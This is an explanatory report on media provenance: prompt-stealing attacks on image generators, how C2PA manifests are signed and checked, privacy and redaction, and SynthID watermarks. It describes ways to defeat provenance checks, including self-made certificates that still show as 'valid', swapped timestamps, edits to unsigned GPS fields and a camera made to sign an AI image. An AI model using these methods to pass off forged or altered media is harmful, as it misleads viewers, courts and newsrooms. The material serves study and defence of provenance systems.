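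Ordinary captioning software does poorly at recovering prompts from pictures. Lepipas and colleagues tried three captioning models on 10,000 pictures from DiffusionDB, and the best averaged a text similarity of 0.41. A caption usually names the main subject but omits the phrases about style and lighting that people add to their prompts.

Methods designed for the purpose do much better. Li and colleagues tested theirs with four image generators and reached a text similarity of up to 0.751 and a picture similarity of up to 0.958. On pictures from unknown generators, its picture similarity was 7.5 per cent higher than that of the strongest earlier method. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used prompts from commercial marketplaces and reports 0.814 for text and 0.912 for pictures. The two studies used different test material, so these scores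 can't be used to rank the methods. Both found that adding noise or overlaying text on the picture gave little protection.

A seller who displays several samples in one style also risks revealing the prompt template behind them. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes methods that recover the template by comparing such pictures. A buyer could then reuse it with new subjects.

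None of these scores means that a method recovered three-quarters or nine-tenths of the prompt's words. Many different prompts can produce much the same picture, so a reconstructed prompt is only one plausible candidate, which limits its value as evidence of intent. The reconstructed prompts for the two near-identical pictures of a flooded street would be nearly identical too, even though one picture was meant as a film set and the other as fake news.

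Removing the metadata protects some secrets much better than others. Nobody can reconstruct an API key, a folder path or an unused note from the pixels, because none of them influenced the picture. The hotel chain's launch date is almost as safe, because it doesn't change how the lighthouse looks. Removing the metadata doesn't protect the seller's carefully worded style, because buyers have to see that style in the sample before they will pay for the prompt.

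## How does a signed C2PA manifest establish where a file came from?

Anyone can change the prompt or model name in a file's plain metadata without leaving a trace. A C2PA manifest makes such changes detectable and identifies the company or product that signed it. It does this by linking the file's bytes to a set of statements, and those statements to a signature that others can check.

### Building the lighthouse manifest

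Suppose an online image service makes the lighthouse picture and signs it. The manifest, shortened and with invented values, might look like this:

```
ASSERTIONS
  c2pa.actions.v2      action: c2pa.created
                       source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  c2pa.hash.data       SHA-256 of the file without the manifest: 8c1f...

CLAIM
  generator            Example Image Maker 2.0
  created_assertions   c2pa.actions.v2    hash: 41d0...
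                       c2pa.hash.data     hash: b97e...

CLAIM SIGNATURE
  signature over the claim, certificates, timestamp
```

The service's software writes the assertions first. Under C2PA's specification, a standard manifest must record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. Here the action is "created", and the source type is IPTC's value for an image made by a generative model.

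The manifest also needs a hard binding, an assertion that contains a hash of the file. Because the manifest usually sits inside the file, writing the hash into it would change the file and make the hash wrong. The software therefore leaves the manifest's own bytes, which C2PA calls an exclusion range, out of the calculation. In a JPEG, the manifest comes before the image data, so its length shifts everything after it. To handle this, the software reserves space filled with zeros, calculates the hash, and then writes the final values into that space.

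The software then creates the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. It signs only the claim, but this protects the rest because each layer contains a hash of the one below. Let *B* be the file's bytes outside the exclusion range, *A* the hard-binding assertion and *C* the claim. Then *A* contains the hash H(*B*), and *C* contains H(*A*). Someone who repaints the sky changes *B*, so its hash no longer matches the one in *A*. They can write the new hash into *A*, but then the hash of *A* no longer matches the one in *C*. If they update *C* as well, the signature fails, and only someone with the private key can make a new one.

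The claim can also separately list "gathered" assertions, which come from sources other than the signer, such as a caption the user typed. The signer takes responsibility for the created assertions but not the gathered ones, so the signature shows only that the caption was in the manifest when the service signed it.

### The certificate and the timestamp

The signature comes with the signer's certificate. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type also used for secure websites and signed PDFs (C2PA, 2025). A certificate authority, an organisation that checks applicants before vouching for their keys, issues and signs the certificate. A higher authority may have signed that organisation's own certificate. The checking software follows this chain upwards, looking for an authority on its trust list.

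C2PA introduced an official trust list with version 2.0 of the standard in January 2024. The list contains authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. Validators, the programs that check manifests, can use additional lists, and some let users add individual signers. A newspaper could add a small agency that the official list doesn't cover in order to recognise its pictures.

Certificates expire, but people may want to check a picture years later. The service can therefore send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The timestamp shows that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. C2PA encourages signers to add a timestamp but doesn't require it. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

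### Links to earlier files

Suppose someone opens the lighthouse picture in a photo editor and adds a boat from another signed picture. The editor writes a new manifest that lists the lighthouse picture as the parent and the boat picture as a component. C2PA calls both pictures ingredients. The editor also checks the two older manifests, records the results and copies the manifests into the new file, so a reader can follow the history back to the image service.

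A later reader can't repeat all of these checks. The lighthouse's old hash matches the picture as it was before the boat was added, and those bytes are no longer in the file, so a validator compares only the newest manifest with the current bytes. It can still check the older signatures, but the reader must trust the editing software that the older manifest belonged to the picture someone opened. Dishonest software could attach the lighthouse's manifest to a different picture.

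Live video and plain text need different methods. A live broadcast has no finished file to hash, so version 2.3 of the specification (December 2025) added rules for checking a stream segment by segment. In its July 2026 FAQ, IPTC (2026) reported successful demonstrations but no live streams signed in regular production. C2PA's announcement of version 2.3 also lists support for plain text documents. These have no metadata area, so the software encodes the manifest as invisible characters within the text.

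### What a validator checks

A validator begins by finding the newest manifest. If the file contains none, it can follow a link to a manifest stored elsewhere. It then checks several things, in any convenient order:

1. The public key confirms the signature on the claim.
2. The certificate leads to an authority on the validator's trust list.
3. The certificate was in force at the time given in a trusted timestamp or, if there is none, is in force now.
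4. No revocation information that the validator has consulted shows that the issuer had cancelled the certificate.
5. Every assertion matches its hash in the claim, and the manifest contains no assertion missing from the claim.
6. Any ingredients pass their own checks.
7. The file's bytes match the hard binding.

C2PA defines "valid" and "trusted" as states of a manifest. OpenAI's checking service adds "invalid" and "not_present", which gives four possible results.

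| Result | What the validator found | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | The checks succeeded, including the one against the trust list | The signer named in the certificate made these statements about this file |
| valid | The signature and hashes match, but the certificate doesn't lead to the trust list | Someone made these statements about this file, but nobody on the list confirms who |
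| invalid | Another check failed, for example because the pixels changed or the certificate expired | The manifest is not reliable evidence, though the cause may be harmless |
| not_present | The validator found no manifest | Nothing about the file's origin |

A manifest can be "valid" without being "trusted". Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, the published code of an open-source C2PA library, still returns "valid" when the only failure is an untrusted certificate. A forger can therefore create a certificate authority, issue a certificate in the name of a famous company, sign a picture with it and get the result "valid". The result is "trusted" only if an authority on the list issued the certificate or the user has chosen to trust it.

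### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed the manifest's statements about the file's bytes, except for any bytes in an exclusion range. If the result is "trusted", an authority on the validator's list has also confirmed whose key it is. A trusted timestamp also proves that the signature existed by a certain time.

The signed statements can still be false, and a validator doesn't examine the picture for signs of AI, as IPTC points out. Under C2PA's current rules, the tool signs the manifest, so a publisher that wants to be named adds a separate identity assertion with its own certificate.

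### The manifests from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's guide for developers includes a sample result that names OpenAI as the issuer and "gpt-image" as the model. It gives the manifest's state as "trusted" and the generation time as 18:34:12 UTC on 27 July 2026. The values are only illustrative, since the sample check is dated in May, before the generation time. A reader can conclude from such a result that OpenAI's key signed a statement that its model made the picture at that time. The signature protects the statement from later changes, but the evidence for the model and the time is OpenAI's word.

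The result also has an "outcome" field, which is "detected" only if the manifest is "trusted" or "valid", names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content. An AI picture with a sound manifest from Adobe would therefore get "not_detected", although other fields could still show Adobe's name and the state of its manifest. A developer who looks only at the outcome could wrongly conclude that the picture has no provenance record.

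Accepting "valid" manifests may also let through forged certificates that name OpenAI. The guide doesn't describe any further check that such a manifest really came from OpenAI, though there may be one. OpenAI may accept "valid" so that the tool can recognise older pictures whose certificates aren't on the current list. Developers who need to be sure of the signer should still require "trusted".

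According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, Claude attaches a Content Credential to supported files such as PNG, JPEG and SVG images. The credential records that the file may have been made or processed with Claude and contains no identifying information about the user. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists support for these credentials in models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, in the products where Claude can create files.

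A "processed" result does not necessarily mean that Claude generated the file. A photographer who asks Claude to convert a photograph to PNG, for example, may get back a genuine photograph with Claude's credential. A website that labelled every file with that credential "AI-generated" would mislabel the photograph. OpenAI's outcome is more specific because it requires a record of AI generation.

The two companies' checking tools also handle the user's file differently. Anthropic's tool runs in the browser, and the file stays on the user's device. Developers who use OpenAI's service send the file to OpenAI, and these checks aren't eligible for Zero Data Retention, an option for customers who don't want the company to store their data. A journalist with an unpublished picture from a confidential source could instead read the manifest with a C2PA program on their own computer.

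### A camera that signed an AI picture

By September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack had shown that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image. The weakness was apparently in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025.

The camera used its own key to sign a picture it hadn't taken, so Horshack didn't need to break the cryptography. The signature was mathematically correct, but the record of the picture's origin was false. A validator could reject the picture only if it had data showing that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

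Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, checked the picture with two programs that C2PA had certified as conforming to its standard. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither showed the revocation.

C2PA's rules help explain this. A validator must use any revocation information stored in the file. If there is none, it may query the certificate's issuer online, but C2PA doesn't require this because the query could reveal which file someone is checking. The stored information is usually a reply the signer obtained from the issuer around the time of signing. If the forger signs before anyone discovers the fault, that reply shows the certificate in good standing, and the specification lets the validator accept it without querying the issuer.

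Golaszewski and colleagues recommend revocation lists, which C2PA doesn't allow signers to use. A validator would download the full list of cancelled certificates and search it on the user's computer, so the issuer wouldn't learn which certificate the user was checking. C2PA objects that such lists can be large and slow to download. But they protect privacy better than asking the issuer about each certificate, so privacy isn't a reason to skip the revocation check.

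### Timestamps, excluded bytes and expired certificates

The Nikon picture is one of several cases in the April 2026 paper by researchers at the US National Security Agency, the firm Hacker Factor and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. In the longer technical study behind it, Golaszewski and colleagues tested version 2.2 of the specification and several validators. They also used formal methods to search a mathematical model of the protocol for possible attacks.

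That analysis found that anyone who has the file can replace its timestamp, because the time-stamping authority signs the claim's signature but nothing in the signed claim refers back to the timestamp. The researchers did this with a test image, and a validator from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community Adobe founded to promote provenance technology, displayed the altered date without a warning.

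The attack can make a signature look newer than it is, but not older, because an honest authority stamps only the current time. The replacement timestamp must also fall within the certificate's validity period. Even so, the attack could help someone pass off an old photograph of a flood as today's news. If the camera had also written the date into a signed assertion, a careful reader would notice two different dates.

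A file can also be changed in its exclusion ranges, the parts its signature doesn't cover. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's GPS location in one of these ranges, which lets someone later remove or replace the location without breaking the signature. The researchers wrote in a false location, and the validator ProofMode Verify displayed it without detecting the change. C2PA has a status code for extra exclusion ranges, but the code is only informational, so the manifest can still be valid. Validators could reduce the danger by clearly separating signed from unsigned information.

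The researchers also found an unaltered picture from a pilot project by the Arizona Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. The paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates, and notes that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an earlier version of the specification, gives an example of a camera photograph whose manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". Under C2PA's rules, that is true only if the signature has a trusted timestamp.

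From these cases, Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails to meet five security goals. C2PA claims only two of them, that validators can detect changes to the claim and that they can detect changes to the parts of the file outside the exclusion range. The researchers added consistent timestamps, agreement between validators and protection of the whole file. Their conclusion about C2PA's own two goals depends mainly on revocation, because someone with a compromised key can sign anything and a validator may not detect it. It doesn't mean that an ordinary user can repaint the signed lighthouse and keep the signature valid, and the researchers describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested".

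### The conformance programme and security levels

C2PA's main safeguard against badly secured signing is its conformance programme. C2PA describes it as a way to hold signing tools, validators and certificate authorities to its requirements. Products that pass appear on a public list. The programme isn't a direct reply to the April paper, since the technical study examined an early version of it.

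Companies that want to sign have to document how their products protect the private key. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says an application covers the product, the systems it depends on, and its protections against misconfiguration and abuse. A successful product receives assurance level 1 or 2. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com, says level 2 is more rigorous and that higher levels often require special hardware to store keys.

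Young and colleagues report that the programme has defined and enforced these security levels for signing certificates since the release of version 2.3. A validator can therefore distinguish a well-protected service from a device with weaker protection. This matters most for cameras, because an attacker can own the device and take it apart. The Microsoft researchers argue that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance. They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a device's hardware that can keep the key out of an attacker's reach. They also note that platforms still have to work out how to show the levels to the public. Until they do, viewers may see the same symbol for weakly and strongly protected devices.

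### Which objections does the programme meet?

Trust lists protect well against invented signers. Someone who issues their own certificate in OpenAI's name can't get it onto the official list, so validators can show that it is untrusted. The security levels also protect well against stolen keys, provided that companies meet the requirements and validators display the level.

The programme is less effective against faults like Nikon's, because hardware that prevents theft doesn't help when the device itself signs the wrong picture. A thorough review might find such a fault before the product goes on sale, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine the product's functions or source code. IPTC also notes that Nikon's cameras use older versions of C2PA, so new requirements may not improve cameras that people already own.

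The two validators that gave opposite verdicts on the Nikon picture had both passed the programme, which contradicts C2PA's claim that it "guarantees interoperability across products". Part of the difficulty is that validators may support different versions of the specification and use different trust lists. Version 2.3 lets software record which version and trust list it used to check an ingredient. This would help an expert explain a disagreement, but two programs could still give a user different answers.

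Certification can't solve the problems with revocation, timestamps and exclusion ranges while the specification permits the behaviour that causes them. A product can follow the specification and still miss a revoked certificate. Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, but according to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4 (April 2026) addressed none of their concerns. Expiry is easier to fix because signers can already add timestamps. C2PA would only need to make them compulsory for records that people have to keep.

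These weaknesses matter more for manifests that attribute a picture to a camera than for those that attribute it to AI. A forger has a strong motive to make an invented scene look like a photograph, and the Nikon fault made that possible. Few people want to forge OpenAI's signature, except to discredit a real photograph by making it look AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic can also keep their signing keys on their own servers, where an attacker can't take the hardware apart as they could with a camera. A "trusted" manifest from either company is therefore good evidence that the company's system made or processed the file. For a photograph that could decide a court case or an election dispute, a careful investigator would check revocation separately and look for the original file.

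## What can a C2PA manifest expose, and how can parts of it be hidden?

Signing a manifest makes the personal details in it harder to deny. Anyone can type a name into a file's plain metadata, but a name that its owner has signed into a C2PA manifest is strong evidence that this person helped make that exact file. How much a manifest reveals depends mostly on the product that writes it and the choices that product gives the user.

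### What the standard requires

C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions and lets companies define more, but it requires only two, the record of actions and the hard binding to the file. The signature adds the signer's certificate. Everything else in the table is optional under the standard, although a product may add it automatically.

| Part of the manifest | Required? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
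| Actions | Yes | Whether a tool created or opened the file, and whether it used AI |
| Hard binding | Yes | Which exact file the manifest belongs to |
| Signer's certificate | Yes | The product or company, and sometimes which files came from one device |
| Trusted timestamp | No | A time by which the signature existed |
| Location and device details | No | Where someone took a photograph, and with what |
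| Thumbnail | No | A small copy of the picture or of an earlier version |
| Ingredients | Only for some files | Earlier pictures, a prompt or a starting image |
| Identity assertion | No | A name, an employer or online accounts |

The lighthouse manifest shown earlier has only the required parts and a timestamp, so the time is the only information in it that could help someone find the user.

Ingredients can reveal what an edit was meant to hide. Suppose a photographer crops a bystander out of a picture of a flooded street. The editing software lists the original as the parent ingredient and may include a thumbnail that still shows the bystander. Young and colleagues want viewers to see such thumbnails, so that a trivial AI edit can't discredit a real photograph, but showing this one could expose the bystander. C2PA's guidance for developers treats thumbnails as optional and warns that a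 thumbnail's own metadata may contain personal information.

An AI tool can also record the prompt or the starting image as an "input" ingredient. The hotel chain's launch plans, which ComfyUI would have saved as plain text, could then end up in a signed manifest instead.

### Adding a person's name

Since version 2.0, the core standard has focused on the software or device that signs the manifest, according to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*. To identify people and organisations, C2PA recommends the specifications of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026) reported in August that the group had approved version 1.3.

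A manifest with a CAWG identity assertion has two signatures. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the named person's credential first signs a list of other assertions and their hashes. The list includes the hard binding, so nobody can move the name to a different picture without breaking the signature. The image tool then signs the claim, which covers the identity assertion and the other assertions. The person's signature indicates that they authorised the file or took part in making it, but doesn't show that they own it.

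The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* lists five kinds of evidence that can support the name: a check of government identity documents, control of a website, membership of an organisation, a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. An organisation can sign with its own certificate. Individuals can use an identity claims aggregator, a company that collects the results of such checks and issues a credential for each file.

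The Content Authenticity Initiative's sample record, issued by Adobe, links one creator's accounts on Instagram, Behance, Twitter and LinkedIn. Three use the name "xyz" and the LinkedIn account belongs to "J Smith", so anyone who reads the manifest can connect the pseudonym to a professional profile.

A named CAWG signer can also describe other people, including those shown in a picture, according to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025). The manifest of someone else's photograph could therefore name a demonstrator who appears in it.

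### The risks for journalists and activists

In its harms modelling, an assessment of how its standard could hurt people, C2PA warns that tools may add sensitive information automatically and may hide this from the user. It also acknowledges that using the tools in a hostile legal or political setting "may result in human rights violations", and that governments, among others, could abuse the system.

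Some creators want their names permanently attached to their work, while others want to remain anonymous. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, warns that products could override C2PA's privacy guidance and that people may trust a file less because it has no C2PA data. A photographer who leaves the data out for safety could therefore lose credibility.

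WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, illustrates the dangers with seven scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She gives her name and email address when she installs it, and by default the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file still contains her name. She could have switched this off, but only in an advanced settings panel she had never opened.

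In another of the scenarios, leaving out names is not enough. A human rights organisation keeps its staff's names out of footage from a war zone, but the manifest still identifies the editing tool. The organisation uses the same tool for videos it publishes under its own name elsewhere, and few other people in the region use it, so a government can work out who filmed the footage.

WITNESS also warns that manifests can reveal patterns across many files. A single recorded time or place may be harmless, but a government that collected hundreds of manifests from one activist photographer could map the photographer's movements over several months.

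These scenarios are fictional, so they don't show how often such exposure happens, but they are based on features that the specifications allow. For example, CAWG's rules let an aggregator add identity information on a person's behalf, so a name could enter a file without the person deciding each time.

### How much does the opt-in design help?

C2PA's main answer to these concerns is that the standard is optional and its users can choose what to include. This is a good answer to the charge that C2PA forces creators to identify themselves, because the core standard doesn't require a personal name and a photographer can sign a picture without a CAWG credential.

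The answer is weaker when the product chooses what data to include. In its specification, C2PA "strongly encouraged" developers to let creators control whether certain data is included, but a product like the filmmaker's could ignore this recommendation and still write valid manifests. C2PA also recommends in its design guidance that tools get clear consent before they start to collect data. In the filmmaker's case, it would have been enough to leave identity off by default and show her the manifest's contents before each export.

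Opting in is also less of a free choice when someone else sets the conditions. The filmmaker would have had to give up her distributors to refuse the software. A government could go further and require journalists to register their identity before publishing, which WITNESS notes would need no change to the specifications. C2PA's published assessment of harms covers only initial adoption, when a few large organisations use the standard. People would probably face more pressure to identify themselves once platforms and audiences expect signed files. C2PA says that people may have legitimate reasons to avoid its tools and that nobody should dismiss their work for it, but it can't control how audiences react.

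### A new key for every photograph

The certificate can expose even a photographer who leaves out every name. If a phone signs all its pictures with one key, anyone can see that they came from the same phone, a property called linkability. Someone could then match an anonymous photograph of a protest to a holiday picture that the photographer posted under their real name. An online image service can avoid this problem by signing all its users' pictures with the same certificate, which identifies only the service.

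*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Google's Pixel 10 phones sign each picture with a new key and certificate, so two photographs from the same phone can't be linked by a shared key. For each picture, the phone creates a key pair in its security chip and asks Google's certificate authority to certify the public key. It sends evidence from its hardware that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure device, so the user doesn't have to sign in to an account.

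The phone can also create trusted timestamps itself, even when it is offline. This helps privacy because the phone doesn't have to contact an outside server that could record the request.

Lynch and Hanna write that neither another person nor Google can use Content Credentials to link someone's pictures. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, is more cautious and points out that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it has issued. One-time keys give the user technical protection from strangers, but protection from Google depends on the company following its policy of not logging information, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a user.

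Paquin compares one-time certificates with three other methods:

| Method | Can readers link the files? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with C2PA today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-issued certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-time certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the certificate | No | No | Only the original signing step |

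A self-issued certificate suits an artist who wants people to recognise all their work as coming from one unnamed person. It can't prove claims that an outsider would have to confirm, such as membership of a news agency, and it won't be on the official trust list that validators check.

If an agency issued one-time certificates to its photographers, it could still identify who received each one, and a court or a government could force it to reveal this. With BBS signatures, the agency would instead sign a credential that lists several facts about the photographer. The photographer could then prove membership in the agency without revealing the other facts or leaving anything that the agency could trace.

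A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For example, someone could prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. A signer could likewise prove that a trusted authority issued their certificate and that the file hasn't changed, while hiding the serial number and public key that would identify them. Paquin has built prototypes of this method and of the BBS method. With zero-knowledge proofs, the camera or phone could keep its current keys, but today's validators would have to be modified to read the anonymised file.

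### Removing an assertion

Redaction removes details that are already in a signed file. For example, an organisation that publishes a human rights defender's footage can redact the defender's name. The organisation still knows who filmed the footage, but the public sees only that an assertion is missing.

The software redacts an assertion with an update manifest, which changes the record without changing the picture. Sample code on Docs.rs shows how to redact camera metadata. The program finds the assertion's address in the older manifest, adds that address to a list of redactions, and records a "redacted" action with the reason "PiiPresent", meaning the assertion contained personally identifiable information.

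The older signature remains valid after redaction because it covers the claim, not the assertions. Redacting a location assertion, for example, deletes the assertion but leaves its hash in the claim, so the signed data doesn't change. A reader can still tell that an assertion is missing and who signed the claim that contains its hash.

An attacker may be able to work out a predictable value from the remaining hash. Suppose the attacker knows that someone took a photograph within a particular 50-by-50-kilometre area, and that the camera recorded positions to the nearest 10 metres. There are 25 million possible positions. If the attacker can also predict the rest of the assertion, they can hash every possibility and look for a match. Software can prevent this by including a long random value in the assertion before hashing it.

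Redaction has other limits, which adding a random value doesn't fix. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA doesn't allow some types of assertion to be redacted. The signer's certificate also stays in the file, so removing the defender's name wouldn't help if the camera had signed other videos with the same key. Copies the defender sent out earlier still contain the redacted information.

An earlier version may also survive in a manifest store, a database that can restore a lost manifest. C2PA warns that someone who looks up the picture there could find information its owner had removed. C2PA therefore recommends that store operators let creators delete or redact entries and decide which manifests the public can search. A newspaper could keep a detailed manifest for its own archive and publish a redacted one.

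The newspaper could also encrypt the location instead of deleting it. C2PA's guidance allows this through a custom assertion that only people with the key can read, so an editor could give the key to a court years later. More drastically, the newspaper could replace the whole history with its own signed manifest. C2PA advises against this in general but accepts that a publisher may sometimes need to do it. Readers would then have to trust the newspaper's account of everything that happened before publication.

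All of these methods weaken the evidence available to the public. If people dispute whether a flood picture was taken in a particular city and its location has been redacted, readers can tell that the camera recorded a location, but not whether it was in that city.

### Proving a location without revealing it

In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (August 2026), Awan and Collomosse propose replacing the exact location with a proof that it lies within a stated distance of a public point. A newspaper could then show that the flood picture was taken within 50 kilometres of a city centre without revealing the photographer's street.

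The method has four steps:

1. The newspaper's software reads the exact location from the manifest that the camera signed.
2. It creates a zero-knowledge proof that this location is within the chosen distance of the public point.
3. It redacts the location and leaves the old hash in the signed claim.
4. It adds the proof to the file in an update manifest.

The second step needs some geometry, because the Earth is round. Let *φ* stand for latitude and *λ* for longitude, with Δ for the difference between the two places. Let *R* be the permitted distance and *E* the Earth's radius. The software calculates:

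```
a  = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)
a* = sin²(R / 2E)
```

The hidden location is close enough if *a* is no greater than *a\**. For a limit of 50 kilometres, *a\** is about 0.0000154. If the photographer stood 0.2 degrees due north of the city centre, about 22 kilometres away, *a* would be about 0.0000030 and the test would succeed. Comparing *a* with *a\** gives the same answer as comparing the distances, without the need to calculate a square root and an inverse sine in the proof.

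Sines and cosines are still a difficulty, since proof systems of this kind work with additions and multiplications. Awan and Collomosse replace them with polynomials that give nearly the same values. They tested the approximation on 20,000 pairs of places. With the polynomials they chose, 99 per cent of the errors were no larger than 36 metres at city scale (50 kilometres), 1.1 kilometres at country scale and 7.6 kilometres at continental scale. More complex polynomials cut the city-scale error to 10 centimetres, but the proof then takes more computation to create.

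On a high-end laptop, creating a proof took 0.64 seconds on average over 100 randomly generated manifests. Checking one took 0.222 seconds, and the proof was 768 bytes, far smaller than a photograph. A newspaper could easily do this for every picture it publishes. The photographer could also create the proof on their own laptop, so the newspaper would never learn the exact location.

The researchers compared three proof systems and chose PLONK. Groth16 made smaller proofs in less time but needed a new setup procedure for each kind of statement. PLONK needs one setup for all statements up to a certain size. Users still have to trust that setup, because anyone who kept its secret values could forge proofs. Bulletproofs needs no trusted setup but took about 1.5 seconds to check even a simpler distance test.

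The same method can hide other data that software compares by distance. Awan and Collomosse applied it to face descriptors, which are lists of numbers that recognition software computes from a face. An actor could register a descriptor along with the terms for using their likeness, and a publisher could check whether a picture matches without seeing the descriptor. With 512 numbers per face, creating a proof took about 6.7 seconds. The result is only as accurate as the face recognition, and the best of the five models tested was wrong for 1.2 per cent of pairs.

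A proof about a photo's location covers the coordinates in the signed manifest, not where the photographer actually stood. If someone had fed the camera a false GPS signal, the proof would be mathematically correct but the conclusion would be wrong. The camera must also have signed the location. The Pixel 10 Pro that Golaszewski and colleagues tested stored it in a part of the file that the signature didn't cover, so a proof about that location would have had no reliable basis.

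The link between the proof and the old hash needs more work. Awan and Collomosse say that the hash ties the proof to the camera's original assertion, but their formal definition only requires the hidden location to match a separate cryptographic commitment, a sealed value that the person making the proof creates. Unless the proof also checks that the hash and the commitment were made from the same location, a dishonest editor could seal a false one. The distance test uses 334 constraints, the basic equations of such a proof, whereas proving a SHA-256 hash usually takes tens of thousands. The reported time of 0.64 seconds therefore almost certainly excludes this check, and a complete version would take longer.

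C2PA also has no standard assertion type for zero-knowledge proofs. The prototype stores its proof as a custom assertion, which the specification permits, but an ordinary validator couldn't check it. Readers would benefit only after C2PA defined a common type and validators added support for it.

Finally, a service that answered any question about a hidden location would soon reveal it. Each answer to "Is it within this distance of that point?" rules out part of the map. If every answer halved the remaining area, about 25 questions would be enough to find the right 10-metre square among the 25 million in the earlier example. A newspaper can avoid this by publishing one fixed proof and refusing to make others. It still has to choose the circle carefully, because a 50-kilometre circle could hide a photographer among millions of people around a large city but might contain only a single village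 in a desert.

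## How does a robust watermark work, and how much can it say?

A robust watermark is harder to remove than a C2PA manifest because it is part of the content itself. But it holds far less information, and detecting it always involves some chance of error.

### How SynthID-Image marks a picture

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version, whose encoder and decoder are both neural networks. The encoder marks the lighthouse picture after an AI model has finished it. The decoder gives any picture a score, which is higher when the picture seems to contain the signal.

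Google trains the two networks together. In simplified form, the training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that

```
minimise    average of  loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked)
subject to  d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε
```

Here *x* is a picture and *τ* is a random edit, such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression. The first loss is high when the decoder fails to find the watermark in an edited picture, and the second is high when it finds a watermark that isn't there. The last line keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and the watermarked picture below a limit *ε*.

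The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image model. Some other systems add the mark during generation, for example by putting a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise. These methods can avoid any loss of quality, but each depends on a particular kind of model, so a company with many models might need many detectors.

The decoder's score needs a threshold. A high threshold causes few false alarms but misses more marked pictures. Gowal and colleagues favour setting it with a calibration set, a collection of pictures known to be unmarked. If *k* of the *n* pictures in this set score at least as high as the lighthouse, then

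```
p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)
```

Suppose 9 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the picture being tested. Then *p* is (9 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.001. A detector that reports a watermark only when *p* is 0.001 or less should wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked picture in 1,000, if new pictures resemble the calibration set. The detector can also compare the score with those of marked pictures and give no answer when the two comparisons are inconclusive.

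### Visibility, robustness and payload

Larger changes to the pixels are easier to detect after editing and can carry more information, but people are more likely to see them. The dusk sky in the lighthouse picture is hard to watermark because small changes can show up in a smooth gradient. Simple logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs are difficult too. Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can leave such pictures unmarked rather than weaken the watermark in all the others.

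During development, Google's researchers compared original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate of 40 to 60 per cent, close to guessing. Outside raters saw only one version of each picture and looked for visible flaws. The researchers considered the watermark invisible if there was no statistically significant difference in flaws between the two versions. The outside test is closer to how people normally see pictures, but a small study could miss a slight difference.

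SynthID-O, the version available to partner companies, can store a payload of 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. That is enough for 17 characters of plain text, so even a short prompt like "a lighthouse at dusk, calm sea" would not fit. A reference number fits easily, because 136 bits allow about 10^41 different values. A provider can use the number to identify the AI model or the partner company and could, in principle, link it to a user's account.

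Reading the whole payload is harder than detecting the watermark. If the decoder reads each bit correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 136 bits right only about 25 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per bit, this rises to 87 per cent. A provider can use some of the bits to correct errors, but this leaves fewer for the message. SynthID-Image handles detection and payload separately, so its decoder may detect the watermark in a damaged picture even when it can't read the reference number.

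### How SynthID-Text chooses words

SynthID-Text adds its watermark while the language model is writing, because readers would notice if software replaced words at random in a finished text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability and chooses at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes only the source of that randomness.

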